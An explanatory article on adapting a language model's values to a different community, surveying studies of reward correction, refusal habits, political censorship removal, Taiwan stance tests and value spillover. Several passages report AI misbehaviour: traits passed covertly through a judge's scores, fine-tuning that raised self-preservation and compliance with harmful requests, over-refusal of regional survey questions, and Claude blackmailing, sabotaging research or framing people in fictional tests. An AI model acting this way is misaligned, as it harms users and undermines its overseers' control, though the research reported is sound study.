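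Subtracting the source reward does not remove a bias that both reward models inherit from the same base model. Suppose the base model adds 0.5 to the score of the secular reply to the Kenyan pupil's question in both reward models. The source raters' rewards of (2, 0) for the secular and religious replies become (2.5, 0), and the target raters' rewards of (0, 1) become (0.5, 1). The difference between the two reward models is still (−2, 1), as it would be without the bias. But tuning has already given the source model rewards of (2.5, 0), so the correction leaves it with (0.5, 1), and it gives the secular reply 38% of the time, compared with 27% without the bias.

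Inherited values come from whoever wrote the pretraining text, a far larger and more mixed group than the source raters, so they may differ from the raters' values. Meta and Google are both American companies, so the gap between Llama and Gemma isn't a gap between two national communities. The measurements also rest mostly on single-word answers, and two models that rank "Freedom" and "Love" in opposite orders might still give a grieving user much the same reply.

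### Traits passed on by a judge model

Developers who have few human raters often use a judge model to score responses. If the judge prefers secular replies, developers can discover this by reading the responses it scores highly. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) found that a judge's preference can also pass to another model through the judge's scores for text unrelated to that preference.

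In the experiments, a small "student" model from the Llama or Qwen family wrote lists of invented words or numbers. A judge model scored each list by the log-probability it assigned to that list. The judge was usually a copy of the student that had been either told in an instruction that it loved a certain animal, such as elephants, or fine-tuned to have that preference. The student wrote eight lists for each prompt, and training raised the probability of the lists that scored above the group's average. The rules for the lists blocked the animals' names.

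Any training of this kind changes a student in ways unrelated to elephants. Kim and Choi therefore ran each experiment twice from the same starting point, the second time with a judge that preferred a different animal, and compared the probabilities the two students assigned to the two animals' names.

The researchers tried 48 combinations of student, judge type, kind of list and pair of animals. Two failed a validity check because the student broke the rules for the lists too often. In 17 of the other 46, the student's preference moved towards its judge's animal by a statistically reliable amount, and six of these involved only numbers. The effects were small. Typically, the ratio between the two names' probabilities differed by about 7% between the paired students. When the researchers sampled answers in twelve combinations, the choice of animal changed in two, but neither result is convincing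 after allowing for the number of tests.

A preference can travel this way because the student's reactions to different pieces of text are linked. Let $B$ be the log of how much more probable the student finds "elephant" than the other animal's name. One training step changes it by approximately

$$\Delta B \approx \eta \sum_i A_i\, k_i$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $A_i$ is the score of list $i$ relative to the others in its group, and $k_i$ measures how much more probable that list becomes when the student's weights move towards preferring elephants. Suppose the judge gives one list a relative score of +1 and another −1, and their values of $k$ are 0.2 and −0.1. The sum is 0.3, so rewarding the first list also makes the student like elephants slightly more. Judges that scored invented words favoured strings sharing letters with their animal's name. With numbers, the name of the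 animal in the instruction changed how large the judge liked the numbers to be.

Kim and Choi confirmed the cause by splitting each score into the average of the two judges' scores and the part on which they differed. Training on the average alone removed the transfer in both combinations they tested, although the student changed as much overall as before. They detected no transfer when the judge came from the other model family or was a larger, 8-billion-parameter model. These judges' scores still reflected their preference but favoured different lists, and rewarding those lists did not push the student in the same direction.

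The same set-up passed on some less benign traits. When judges were told to value rude, harsh or persuasive answers, six of twelve combinations showed a reliable effect at the end of training, though in two of them the student moved away from the judge's trait. The students' implied choices shifted by at most one percentage point. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) found that even labels marking which of two number lists is better can pass on a liking for an animal, but the effect was not consistent across animals.

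None of these experiments involved a community's values. They are most relevant when the judge and the student are the same model, as when a developer uses the source model's implicit reward to label prompts on which the communities agree. Even labels for explanations of fractions could then slightly reflect the source community's other preferences. Judging by the size of the effects, openly biased labels are a much bigger problem. For example, if the judge picks the secular reply whenever there is one, the student learns directly from the labels to prefer secular replies.

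### Refusal habits

Safety training teaches a model which subjects to avoid, and the people who choose those subjects may have in mind a different society from the one that later uses the model. In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) looked for the effects in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa. They asked 26 models 864 questions from the World Values Survey and the Arab Opinion Index and compared the results with 1.53 million answers from people in those countries.

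The researchers classed 47 questions, such as how important family is, as benign. They classed 29 as sensitive because Western safety training commonly targets their subjects, which include acceptance of gay people, domestic violence, gender equality and religious tolerance. The other 788 concern values that this training does not usually target.

The instruction-tuned models refused 23.9% of the sensitive questions and 12.4% of the benign ones. The gap was widest, at 37.6 points, for ALLaM-7B, an Arabic-specialised model. Building a model for Arabic speakers evidently does not get rid of such refusals, although ALLaM's developers may have wanted it to avoid these subjects. Refusal rates did not consistently rise or fall with model size. GPT-5 refused both kinds of question at nearly the same rate and gave the most accurate answers to the sensitive ones.

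OLMo-32B, which is available at each stage of training, refused more of the sensitive questions as training progressed. It refused 9.3% after learning to follow instructions, 18.6% after preference tuning and 35.7% after a final round of reinforcement learning. Its remaining answers did not become less accurate.

Zahraei and colleagues measured accuracy as

$$1 - \frac{|\hat y - y|}{y_{\max}-y_{\min}}$$

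where $\hat y$ is the model's answer, $y$ is the country's average answer, and the bottom line is the length of the answer scale. If a country averages 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 4 and the model says 2.5, the score is 0.70. They also estimated what a model would have said when it refused, using the probabilities it gave to the answer options as the refusal began. On the sensitive questions, these withheld answers scored 0.718, compared with 0.690 for the answers that models gave. The withheld answers were also closer to the survey in how they were spread across the options, and they were the more accurate ones for 19 of the 23 models that had gone through alignment training.

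The researchers conclude that safety training often blocks what a model has learned about these countries without erasing it. If so, a developer would not need to teach the model everything again. But the scores differ by less than a tenth of a point on a four-point scale. The two averages also cover different sets of questions, and models may refuse more often where a country's opinion is easier to predict. Questions about gay people, for instance, had the highest refusal rate of any subject, and a model that has learned that most respondents disapprove can predict the average answer well.

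The evidence also comes from only 29 questions, which the researchers chose themselves. They repeated the analysis on 222 questions that three language models had rated as most sensitive. In most of the instruction-tuned models, the withheld answers to the added questions were still spread more like the survey answers, but the gap in average scores did not hold. Zahraei and colleagues take this to mean that the effect is limited to subjects that safety training targets, but it could also be a peculiarity of the original questions.

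On nine of the 29 questions, mostly about gender equality, the models answered readily, but their answers were far from the survey averages. On another eleven, they often refused but were fairly accurate when they did answer. A developer who counted only refusals would miss the inaccurate answers to the first nine. Zahraei and colleagues expect that only training data from the region will change those answers.

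They take no position on whether a model should express a country's majority view when it differs from Western norms. Some Moroccans or Iranians may prefer a model that avoids these subjects. A developer may also deliberately keep the source community's caution about, for example, justifying violence against a wife. The refusals in this study, however, remained in models that developers had never checked against the opinions of people in Algeria or Iraq.

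### Removing political restrictions

Perplexity, an American search company, made an unusually public attempt to remove the values a model came with. It retrained DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released with open weights, and published the result as R1 1776. The technology news site The Decoder reported that the original model answered questions about subjects censored in China with approved Communist Party messaging. According to Perplexity's *R1 1776*, the aim was to remove "Chinese Communist Party censorship" while keeping the model's reasoning ability.

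These restrictions do not simply record what Chinese people prefer, because Chinese regulations require public AI services to follow "core socialist values" and forbid content that would "incite the splitting of the country". *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) compared ten models from China, the United States and the open-weight community, and found that the Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse a request about China than the same request about a foreign or fictional country. Perplexity wanted the model to give "unbiased, accurate, and factual information" rather than match a community's measured preferences, and it did not ask any population to rate the replies.

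Perplexity tested R1 1776 on more than 1,000 examples in several languages. Human annotators and judge models assessed how likely the model was to evade a question or give an overly sanitised answer. The company reported that the model remained "fully 'uncensored'" on this test and matched the original model on mathematics and reasoning.

An independent audit found refusals that this test had missed. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) examined a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776, much smaller than the 671-billion-parameter model on Perplexity's page. At full precision, it answered questions on subjects that are politically sensitive in China. But when the researchers stored its weights as 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, it refused ten groups of these topics. Asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, the full-precision version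 described the pro-democracy demonstrations, and the 8-bit version replied that it could not answer.

Companies quantize models, storing their weights at lower precision, to make them cheaper to run. Quantization probably brought the refusals back because retraining had changed many weights only slightly. For example, if retraining moves a weight from 0.412 to 0.414 and storage keeps only two decimal places, both values become 0.41 and the change is lost. Rager and colleagues did not test this explanation. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's paid service was using the quantized version, while its developers had evaluated the full-precision one. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. Developers who adapt a model should test the exact version that people will use.

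The audit also shows how such restrictions can pass from one model to another. The 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model is Meta's Llama 3.3 with further training by DeepSeek on R1's outputs. It refused to discuss these political subjects, although the original Llama did not. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites other research in which R1's restrictions appeared in several languages and passed to models trained on its answers. A developer who uses another company's model to write training examples may therefore import that model's restrictions as well as its reasoning.

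Refusals are only the most visible kind of restriction. According to *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), DeepSeek's model also gives answers that replace critical material with official framing. A test that measures only refusals would count such an answer as a success.

### A political stance without refusals

*Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (Ko, 2026) uses the dispute over Taiwan to test whether a model that no longer refuses also loses its political leaning. The People's Republic of China (PRC) claims Taiwan as part of its territory. The government in Taipei, officially the Republic of China (ROC), administers the island and rejects the PRC's authority over it. The paper measures which side's statements a model affirms. Ko is a member of Taiwan's legislature and discloses that the ROC side of the test reflects the author's own position.

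The test uses 16 pairs of statements about sovereignty. One statement in each pair agrees with the ROC's position and the other with the PRC's. The score for a pair is

$$d = P(\text{yes}\mid \text{ROC statement}) - P(\text{yes}\mid \text{PRC statement})$$

An average of +1 means that the model always affirms the ROC statements and rejects the PRC ones, and −1 means the reverse. An average of 0 means that it favors neither side. The scores measure which side the model leans toward, not whether that side is right.

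Ko put the statements to the models in English and in both forms of written Chinese. People in Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau use Traditional characters, while mainland China, Singapore and Malaysia use Simplified ones. A program converted one script into the other without changing the words. The models were Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, from the American company NVIDIA, and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, from Alibaba. Ko tested the original version of each model and one that other people had altered to stop it refusing.

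| Model | Traditional | Simplified | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolt, original | +0.58 | +0.05 | +0.57 |
| Bolt, altered | +0.61 | +0.11 | +0.62 |
| Qwen, original | −0.07 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Qwen, altered | +0.20 | −0.15 | +0.20 |

The script affected Bolt's answers far more than the alteration did. The original version gave "yes" a 91% probability for the statement "Taiwan is part of the PRC" in Simplified characters, 6% in Traditional characters and 3% in English. All four models scored at least +0.92 in both scripts and English on similar statements about Japan, New Zealand and South Korea, so Bolt was not simply worse at reading Simplified Chinese.

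The altered Qwen moved towards the ROC's position but still affirmed Beijing's central claim. It gave "Taiwan is part of the PRC" a probability of 77% in Traditional characters, 98% in Simplified characters and 80% in English. The original Qwen had refused 23 of 27 requests about the 1989 Tiananmen protests, and the altered version refused none. The altered version still sometimes used official Chinese names for the protests, such as "political turmoil", in its own voice. Bolt used such terms only when reporting the Chinese government's view.

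Ko's first, smaller trial suggested that Bolt's refusals were hiding a pro-Beijing leaning, because the altered version answered "yes" when asked whether Taiwan is part of the PRC. The full study did not support this. In Traditional characters, the alteration raised the probability of that answer from 42% to 60%, but it also raised the probability that Bolt would call Taiwan a country from 22% to 51%. The altered model had mostly become more likely to say yes to any question, which could not be detected by asking only one.

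The wording of the statements also affected the scores. When Ko replaced "Taiwan" with "the Republic of China (Taiwan)" and named the PRC in full, every model scored higher in every script. The original Bolt's probability of affirming the PRC's claim in Simplified characters fell from 91% to 23%, but the gap between its scores in the two scripts fell only slightly, from 0.53 to 0.49. Neither wording is neutral, because people in Taiwan disagree about what to call the state and how it relates to China.

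Pretraining text may explain the gap between scripts. Ko examined 740,000 Chinese web documents and found typical PRC terms in 14.5% of the Simplified documents that mention Taiwan and 3.9% of the Traditional ones. A model trained on such text might use the script as a clue to who is writing. But Ko's documents came from a public collection, not from either model's training data, and NVIDIA also used material generated by Chinese models in later training. If pretraining is the cause, Bolt's leaning in Simplified Chinese comes from the people who wrote the web pages and need not match what NVIDIA's raters rewarded.

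A four-sentence system prompt overrode the altered Qwen's leaning. The prompt stated the ROC's position and asked the model not to present Beijing's claims as fact, and the model's scores rose to between +0.93 and +0.97. Since the prompt supplied most of the answers, this mainly shows that the model follows instructions. Ko expects that a prompt stating the opposite position would also work, but did not try one.

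The study covers only two model families, both heavily compressed, and some of its statements concern what should happen to Taiwan rather than facts. No users in either place rated the answers. Readers in mainland China might prefer Bolt's replies in Simplified characters to those in Traditional characters, but some users of Simplified Chinese live in Singapore or Malaysia, so a model cannot identify the community it is serving from the script alone.

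### The same model in different languages

The language of the conversation can affect how strongly the source community's values show in a model's answers. In Zahraei and colleagues' tests, models were less accurate on average in Arabic, Persian or Turkish than in English. Their answers also varied less by country. In Arabic, a model gave the same answer for all 14 Arabic-speaking countries on 66.5% of questions, compared with 46.5% in English. Poorer command of these languages may account for some of the lost accuracy.

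Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, looked at real conversations instead of survey questions. Anthropic sampled 309,815 conversations in which people asked Claude for something subjective, such as feedback or personal advice, drawing equally on three models and the 20 languages people use most with Claude. A Claude model marked which of 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy, each reply expressed. Anthropic then used a statistical method to find which values tended to appear together, after adjusting for the task, the topic and the values the user had expressed.

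This produced four scales, including one from warmth to rigour and one from deference to caution. Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic, where it was more likely to joke and affirm people's ideas. It leaned most towards rigour in English and Russian, where it more often challenged assumptions and asked for evidence. It was most deferential in Arabic and most cautious in English. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and get different impressions of its quality.

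The Decoder pointed out that the scales together capture only about 15% of the variation between conversations that remains after the adjustments. A model from the same family assigned the labels, and Anthropic could not fully rule out that the model labelled some languages differently from others.

Anthropic does not know what causes the differences. It trains Claude on a constitution, a written statement of the values the model should have. *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) observes that particular groups of people write such documents, so the resulting models may reflect their cultural perspectives. If this training works best in languages with plenty of data, the intended values would be strongest in English and weaker in Hindi, where habits from pretraining would have more influence. Hindi speakers would then be getting a less finished version of the model.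 Claude may instead have learned that Hindi speakers expect a warmer tone, which would mean it has partly adapted to them. Anthropic says it does not yet know which differences the speakers of each language would want.

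## Which other values and behaviours change unintentionally?

Suppose a developer trains the Kenyan schools' assistant to give more religious replies. The assistant still praises individual achievement as much as before, which is carry-over. It also starts telling pupils to obey their teachers without argument. This is spillover, a change in a value or behaviour that the developer did not mean to change.

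Developers find carry-over by comparing the adapted model with the target community, and spillover by comparing it with the model before adaptation. Spillover can be welcome. For example, greater deference to teachers might be an accident of training, or it might be part of the outlook the target raters have in mind when they choose religious replies.

### Schwartz's circle of values

Many researchers use a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz to judge which values belong together. The theory arranges ten basic values in a circle: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare). People who care a lot about one value tend to care about its neighbours too, and less about the values on the opposite side. For example, achievement is next to power, and self-direction is roughly opposite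 conformity.

Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, turn the circle into numbers. They use a longer list of 20 values, spaced 18° apart, and define the expected similarity of two values $k$ steps apart as

$$T = \cos(18^\circ \times k)$$

Neighbouring values have an expected similarity of 0.95, values five steps apart 0, and opposite values −1. By this measure, a developer who strengthens tradition should expect conformity to rise and self-direction to fall.

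The circle describes a general tendency among people, so a developer can't use it to determine whether the Kenyan parents who want religious replies also want their children to defer to authority.

### Training one value into a model

Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, trained models to express fifteen values, one at a time. They first used a Mistral model to list the values expressed in each reply in four public preference datasets. For each target value, they kept the pairs in which exactly one reply expressed it, and marked that reply as preferred even if the original rater had rejected it. They trained eight models on these pairs with DPO and added a system prompt with an instruction to express the same value. The models then wrote 6,360 texts about political issues, and the Mistral model listed the values expressed in them.

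The table shows some results for the models that already followed instructions before this training.

| Value trained in | Other values the models expressed most often |
|---|---|
| Creativity | Innovation, inclusivity, empathy, understanding |
| Honesty | Respect, transparency, fairness, accuracy |
| Justice | Fairness, accountability, equality, transparency |
| Deception | Transparency, accountability, understanding, respect |
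| Violence | Respect, understanding, inclusivity, justice |

Some of the values that appear together are close to synonyms, such as justice and fairness. The models trained towards deception and violence mostly expressed the opposite, probably because earlier safety training outweighed the new data. However, the lists show only which values were most common, so we can't tell from them which ones rose. "Understanding" is among the top five for 11 of the 15 values, so we learn little about deception from finding it on that list.

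In these models, the prompt increased expression of the target value much more than training did. The instruction-tuned OLMo model expressed the value in 2.7% of texts at first, 3.9% after training alone, 53.8% with the prompt alone and 56.4% with both. The researchers measured side effects with both in place, so some of those effects may come from the prompt. A developer who prompts a model instead of training it therefore can't assume that its other values will stay the same.

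Arora and colleagues also gave the models 500 harmful requests. Models trained in empathy, honesty, legality or privacy refused more often. Those trained in violence or deception refused less often, and those trained in creativity refused even less. All the requests were harmful, so the test doesn't show whether the more cautious models would also refuse harmless ones.

Training for any of the fifteen values made the models express more empathy and validate users more. Models trained for humour were also more likely to claim to have a physical body. Arora and colleagues take the extra validation as a sign of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, though they did not test whether the models agreed with false statements. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics barely changed, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed these changes in behaviour.

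Validation rose whichever value the researchers chose, so the particular value is unlikely to be the cause. Any training on these datasets might have had the same effect, as might any prompt asking a model to express a value. Arora and colleagues compared their models with the untouched originals, but that comparison can't separate these explanations. Also comparing them with a model trained on neutral data would have helped.

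### Predicting what else will change

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. They studied 24 traits, including cooperation, care for the user and power-seeking, in Qwen3.5-9B, its base version and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. They raised one trait at a time by up to four methods: a system prompt, eight examples in the prompt, fine-tuning on 50 examples, and reinforcement learning with the trait's score as the reward. After each change, a judge model scored the answers on all 24 traits from 0 to 100. They had already removed or rewritten test questions that measured several traits at once.

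They define the spillover from trait $A$ to trait $B$ as

$$S(A \to B) = \frac{\ell_B^{\text{after}} - \ell_B^{\text{before}}}{\sigma_B}$$

where $\ell_B$ is the average score for $B$ after a logit transformation, and $\sigma_B$ is the standard deviation of the transformed scores. The transformation stretches the ends of the scale. A rise from 5 to 20 counts as 1.49 before the division, and a rise from 50 to 65 counts as 0.61. This makes sense for dangerous traits, because the step from almost never to sometimes matters a great deal.

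The other traits typically moved about a quarter as far as the target, but some of the changes were worrying. Fine-tuning for cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 and punitiveness by 0.62. Training a model to claim to be sentient raised self-preservation by 1.10, and training it in rule-based ethics raised self-preservation by 0.57. Each increase occurred in all three models.

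The researchers then tried to predict the spillover from fine-tuning. The table gives the rank correlation between each prediction and the observed spillover, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Basis for the prediction | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other two models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt asking the same model for the trait | 0.58 |
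| The average effect of fine-tuning for other traits | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning for the same trait | 0.42 |
| Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 | about 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on neutral data | 0.34 |
| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's forecast of its own changes | 0.24 |
| The effect in the opposite direction, from $B$ to $A$ | 0.18 |

Running the same experiment on another model predicted the unintended changes best, and reasoning about which traits belong together did much worse. For example, fine-tuning for cooperation made the model less agreeable and less caring towards the user, although human psychology suggests that both traits would increase.

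Prompting is the most useful of these predictors in practice. Before paying for fine-tuning, a developer could use a system prompt to ask the model to show the intended value, then measure what else changes. But this is only a rough test and would miss some of the changes that fine-tuning causes.

### How much is training drift?

Hunter and colleagues found that some traits moved in the same direction whichever trait they trained. They call this drift, and estimate it for each trait by averaging the effects of fine-tuning for each of the others. In Qwen3.5-9B, care for the user fell by 0.99 on average, and compliance with harmful requests rose by 0.56. They also fine-tuned each model on three datasets that targeted no particular trait. This lowered Qwen's care for the user by 0.34 and raised its compliance by 0.15.

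Qwen3.5-9B drifted towards its base model. Across the 24 traits, the correlation between drift and the original difference between the two models was 0.88. Further fine-tuning apparently undoes some of the earlier alignment, including parts a developer would want to keep. This is the reverse of carry-over, because habits that the source community's raters had rewarded fade without anyone choosing to remove them.

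Drift accounts for only roughly 34% of the variation in ranks, and neutral training for about 12%, estimated by squaring the rank correlations. The neutral datasets also moved traits only about half as far as typical spillover did. The measured drift therefore probably includes some effect of training on any strongly marked trait, as well as the effect of fine-tuning itself.

A model's traits can also move towards those of the model that wrote its training examples, as a small Llama model's did in an earlier version of the experiment. The correlation was 0.90 when the writer was Qwen3-8B and 0.71 when it was GPT-4.1 mini, but no better than chance when it was Nemotron. DeepSeek's political restrictions probably passed to a Llama model in the same way.

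The researchers ran each combination only once, and they acknowledge that no set of natural replies expresses a single trait. Some of the "spillover" from cooperation may therefore have been present in the cooperative examples themselves. A developer's own data will have the same problem, so Hunter and colleagues' advice to repeat safety tests after any fine-tuning applies whatever the cause. A developer who trains the schools' assistant only on questions about religion should still check whether it refuses requests for help in hurting a classmate. Comparing it with a second copy trained on neutral data would show how much of any change is due to drift.

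### Is spillover a fault?

The Gram-matrix correction for steering vectors treats changes in other values as errors and cancels them. Abootorabi and colleagues, by contrast, think a vector that captures what tradition means should also strengthen conformity and weaken self-direction, because these values are connected in people. A vector that changes only tradition may produce the expected answer through a shortcut.

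They built vectors for all 20 values and compared the similarities between them with the circle. The table gives the rank correlations for Qwen3.5-9B.

| Source of the vector | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered activations | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Average difference | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Average difference, sparse features | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| BiPO, learned from preferences | 0.12 | −0.01 |
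| Learned from answer probabilities | 0.11 | 0.06 |

Average-difference vectors partly reproduce the circle. The learned vectors do not, although they changed the target value about as well. The researchers also steered towards each value in turn and measured how often the model picked answers that fit the other 19. Neighbouring values tended to gain more than opposing ones with average-difference vectors, but there was almost no such pattern with the learned vectors.

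This does not show that average-difference vectors have smaller side effects. Before comparing the vectors, Abootorabi and colleagues subtracted the average of all 20, and they also removed each vector's average effect from the steering test results. This measure would not penalise a vector that strengthened every value at once, though a developer would care very much about that effect. The steering test used only about 20 multiple-choice questions per value, and such tests can miss damage to written answers. The circle also fits the instruction-tuned model less well, which is the kind a developer would usually adapt.

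Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion about whether models share people's value structure. They had two small models, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, play 100 invented people and answer yes-or-no questions about 17 values, then repeated the questions while amplifying individual features from a sparse autoencoder. An algorithm used the answers to draw a causal graph for each model, showing which values seemed to influence which others. The researchers compared these graphs with a reference graph that GPT-4o had drawn from Schwartz's theory.

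The graphs' predictions were tested with new roles and questions. When a role changed one value in Gemma, 69% of the values that Gemma's own graph predicted would also change did so, as did 56% of those it predicted would stay the same. For the reference graph, the figures were 51% and 60%, so the values it predicted would stay the same changed more often than those it predicted would change. This was true of the reference graph in all four combinations of model and steering method.

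Kang and colleagues conclude that the models' values have a different structure from people's, but their reference graph contains no human data. The graph is GPT-4o's interpretation of Schwartz's circle, which shows which values rise and fall together but not which ones cause others to change, so GPT-4o had to supply the causal directions. The study still gives developers good reason not to rely on such a graph, though even the models' own graphs missed many changes.

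It also found that role prompts changed more values than amplifying a feature did. On average, a role changed 14.6 of Gemma's 17 values and 7.7 of Llama's, while amplifying a feature changed just over four in either model. Broad changes are not surprising, because each role included a name, gender, job and personality type. A prompt telling a model to be a teacher in Nairobi also combines several traits, so it changes many things at once.

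Prompting for a single value can also raise a different value more than the intended one. In *Value Portrait*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) prompted GPT-4o to express benevolence. Its benevolence score rose by only 0.11, while its security score rose by 1.08, even though security is not next to benevolence on the circle. Han and colleagues think GPT-4o lacks a deep understanding of benevolence, but most models they tested already scored high on it, so the score may have had little room to rise.

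Schwartz's circle can help developers decide what to measure, but it should not define success. Suppose a vector makes replies both more religious and more deferential. That is helpful if Kenyan raters want both changes, but it is a fault if they want religious replies that encourage pupils to think for themselves, even if Schwartz's theory predicts the added deference. A rise in compliance with harmful requests is a fault in either case.

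### Holding other values still

One way to limit spillover is to include the other values in the training data. In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on survey ratings. They wrote 594 statements expressing Schwartz's ten values and asked each model to rate from 1 to 6 how much each statement motivated it. To weaken a value, they changed all its ratings to 1, left the ratings for the other nine values unchanged, and trained the model on the full survey.

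On new statements, the target value's rating fell by 2.3 to 2.6 points on average, while the others moved by only 0.2 to 0.6. However, the training explicitly taught the models to leave the other ratings alone, and the test used the same survey format. The result shows that developers can limit spillover to values they include in the survey, but it provides little evidence about values they leave out.

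The researchers also tested some of the models in text adventures that reward players for reaching goals. Weakening the value of achievement in the models lowered their game scores, as expected, and also reduced their ethical violations. Weakening the value of power reduced violations in Qwen and Falcon but increased them in Llama. A model's behaviour in other settings may therefore change even when its survey ratings barely do.

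### When the change is too narrow

Training can also fail in the opposite way, by changing a model only in situations that resemble the examples. The schools' assistant might learn to give the religious reply when a pupil asks about God but still give a secular reply to a pupil whose grandmother has died.

In Nie and colleagues' study, the models' survey ratings for conformity fell, but their judgments of other people's behaviour did not shift to match. The researchers tested these judgments on Reddit posts in which people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They scored how far each model's verdicts moved in the direction expected from a weaker commitment to the value. For five other values, the verdicts moved in the expected direction in all three models, but for conformity they moved slightly the opposite way in all three, with scores between −2.4 and −3.6.

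The wording of the statements was partly responsible. About 75% of the conformity statements contained words of restraint, such as "follow" or "obey". When the researchers rewrote them to describe things a person actively does, the scores rose to between 2.0 and 3.6. Rewriting statements about self-direction, benevolence and universalism with words of restraint weakened their effects. This matters for adapting a model to a more traditional community, because statements about security, conformity and tradition used words of restraint about three times as often as the rest.

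*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of narrowness in Anthropic's attempts to stop Claude from behaving badly in fictional tests, where it could reach a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which an assistant behaved well reduced the rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the example replies also discussed the ethics of the situation, and to about 1% with a larger dataset of this kind. However, training on scenarios so close to the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits.

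Another dataset contains conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. Training on it matched the best result on the fictional tests with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and did better in the broader audit. The most important step was having Claude rewrite each reply to fit its constitution. Without that step, the rate of bad behaviour was 19%. Kutasov and colleagues believe the dataset worked because it taught both good actions and the reasons for them.

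Anthropic has not solved the problem. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

A set of examples can fit more than one rule. The religious reply to the pupil's question fits both "affirm belief in God when someone asks about it" and "take the user's faith into account", but only the second rule would change the reply about the grandmother. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed that earlier training can influence which rule a model learns. They first trained models on synthetic documents discussing a specification of the model's intended values. Two models that then received identical alignment training could adopt different values if their specifications differed.

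A developer could try the same approach with a community's explanations, such as the reasons annotators gave for their choices in the Community Alignment dataset. Training on documents based on those reasons might help a model apply the community's values to new questions. Nobody has tested this for adapting a model to another community. In its experiments, Anthropic taught a single written constitution, whereas members of a community may choose the same reply for different reasons.

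## How can one tell whether the result fits the target community?

Suppose raters from the source and target communities judge the same 1,000 pairs of replies, and the two majorities agree on 700 of them. A model that always follows the source majority scores 70% against the target majority before any adaptation. If adaptation raises the score to 75%, the developer cannot tell from the score alone what changed, because many combinations of gains on the 300 disputed pairs and losses on the other 700 give the same total of 750.

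| Model | Correct on the 700 shared pairs | Correct on the 300 disputed pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged source model | 700 | 0 | 70% |
| Lightly re-aimed | 690 | 60 | 75% |
| Strongly re-aimed | 600 | 150 | 75% |

On the 300 pairs where the two communities disagree (the disagreement set), the lightly re-aimed model still gives the source community's answer four times out of five. The strongly re-aimed model gives the target community's answer half the time, but it now gets wrong 100 pairs on which everyone agrees. Developers should report the score on the disagreement set separately. Oh et al. did something similar for SCPO, but their second test set contained the general model's errors instead of measured differences between two communities.

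A disagreement set must be built with some care, because chance alone can make two communities appear to differ. If both are evenly split on a pair and 11 people from each rate it, the two majorities will differ half the time. Developers can keep only pairs with a clear majority in each community, and use half the raters to select the pairs and the other half to score the model. The set also has to be large, since a measured score of 20% has a margin of error of about 4.5 points with 300 pairs and about 14 points with 30.

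### Distance to the source, the target and an unrelated community

On a disputed pair, a model must pick either the target's answer or the source's, but on a survey question with more options it can match neither. Suppose the source community averages 80 on a scale from 0 to 100, the target averages 30, and the re-aimed model answers 50. Its distance to the target has fallen from 50 to 20, and its distance to the source has risen from 0 to 30. A model that answered every question near the middle of the scale would produce the same numbers, so these distances alone don't show that the model has learned the target's preferences.

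*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) compared models' answers for many countries with survey results on six cultural dimensions. The models' answers for different countries were very close together, near the middle of almost every dimension. The study concludes that distance from the real survey results is not enough to judge fit, so it also considers how far a model's answers for a country depart from the global average.

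One can also measure the model's distance to a community that the adaptation did not target, as a placebo. If an unrelated community averages 40 in the example, the model's distance to it has fallen from 40 to 10, the same 30-point drop as for the target. There is then no sign that the model has learned anything specific to the target. The placebo community should be about as far from the source as the target is, and should differ from the target on the questions in the test. Uganda would be a poor placebo for Kenya, because many changes that suit Kenyans would also suit Ugandans.

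Even neighbouring countries can differ enough for this check to work. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* collected values and judgments from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. A small random part of a community's own sample gave a better estimate of its values than another community's answers did.

### Asking the same question in different forms

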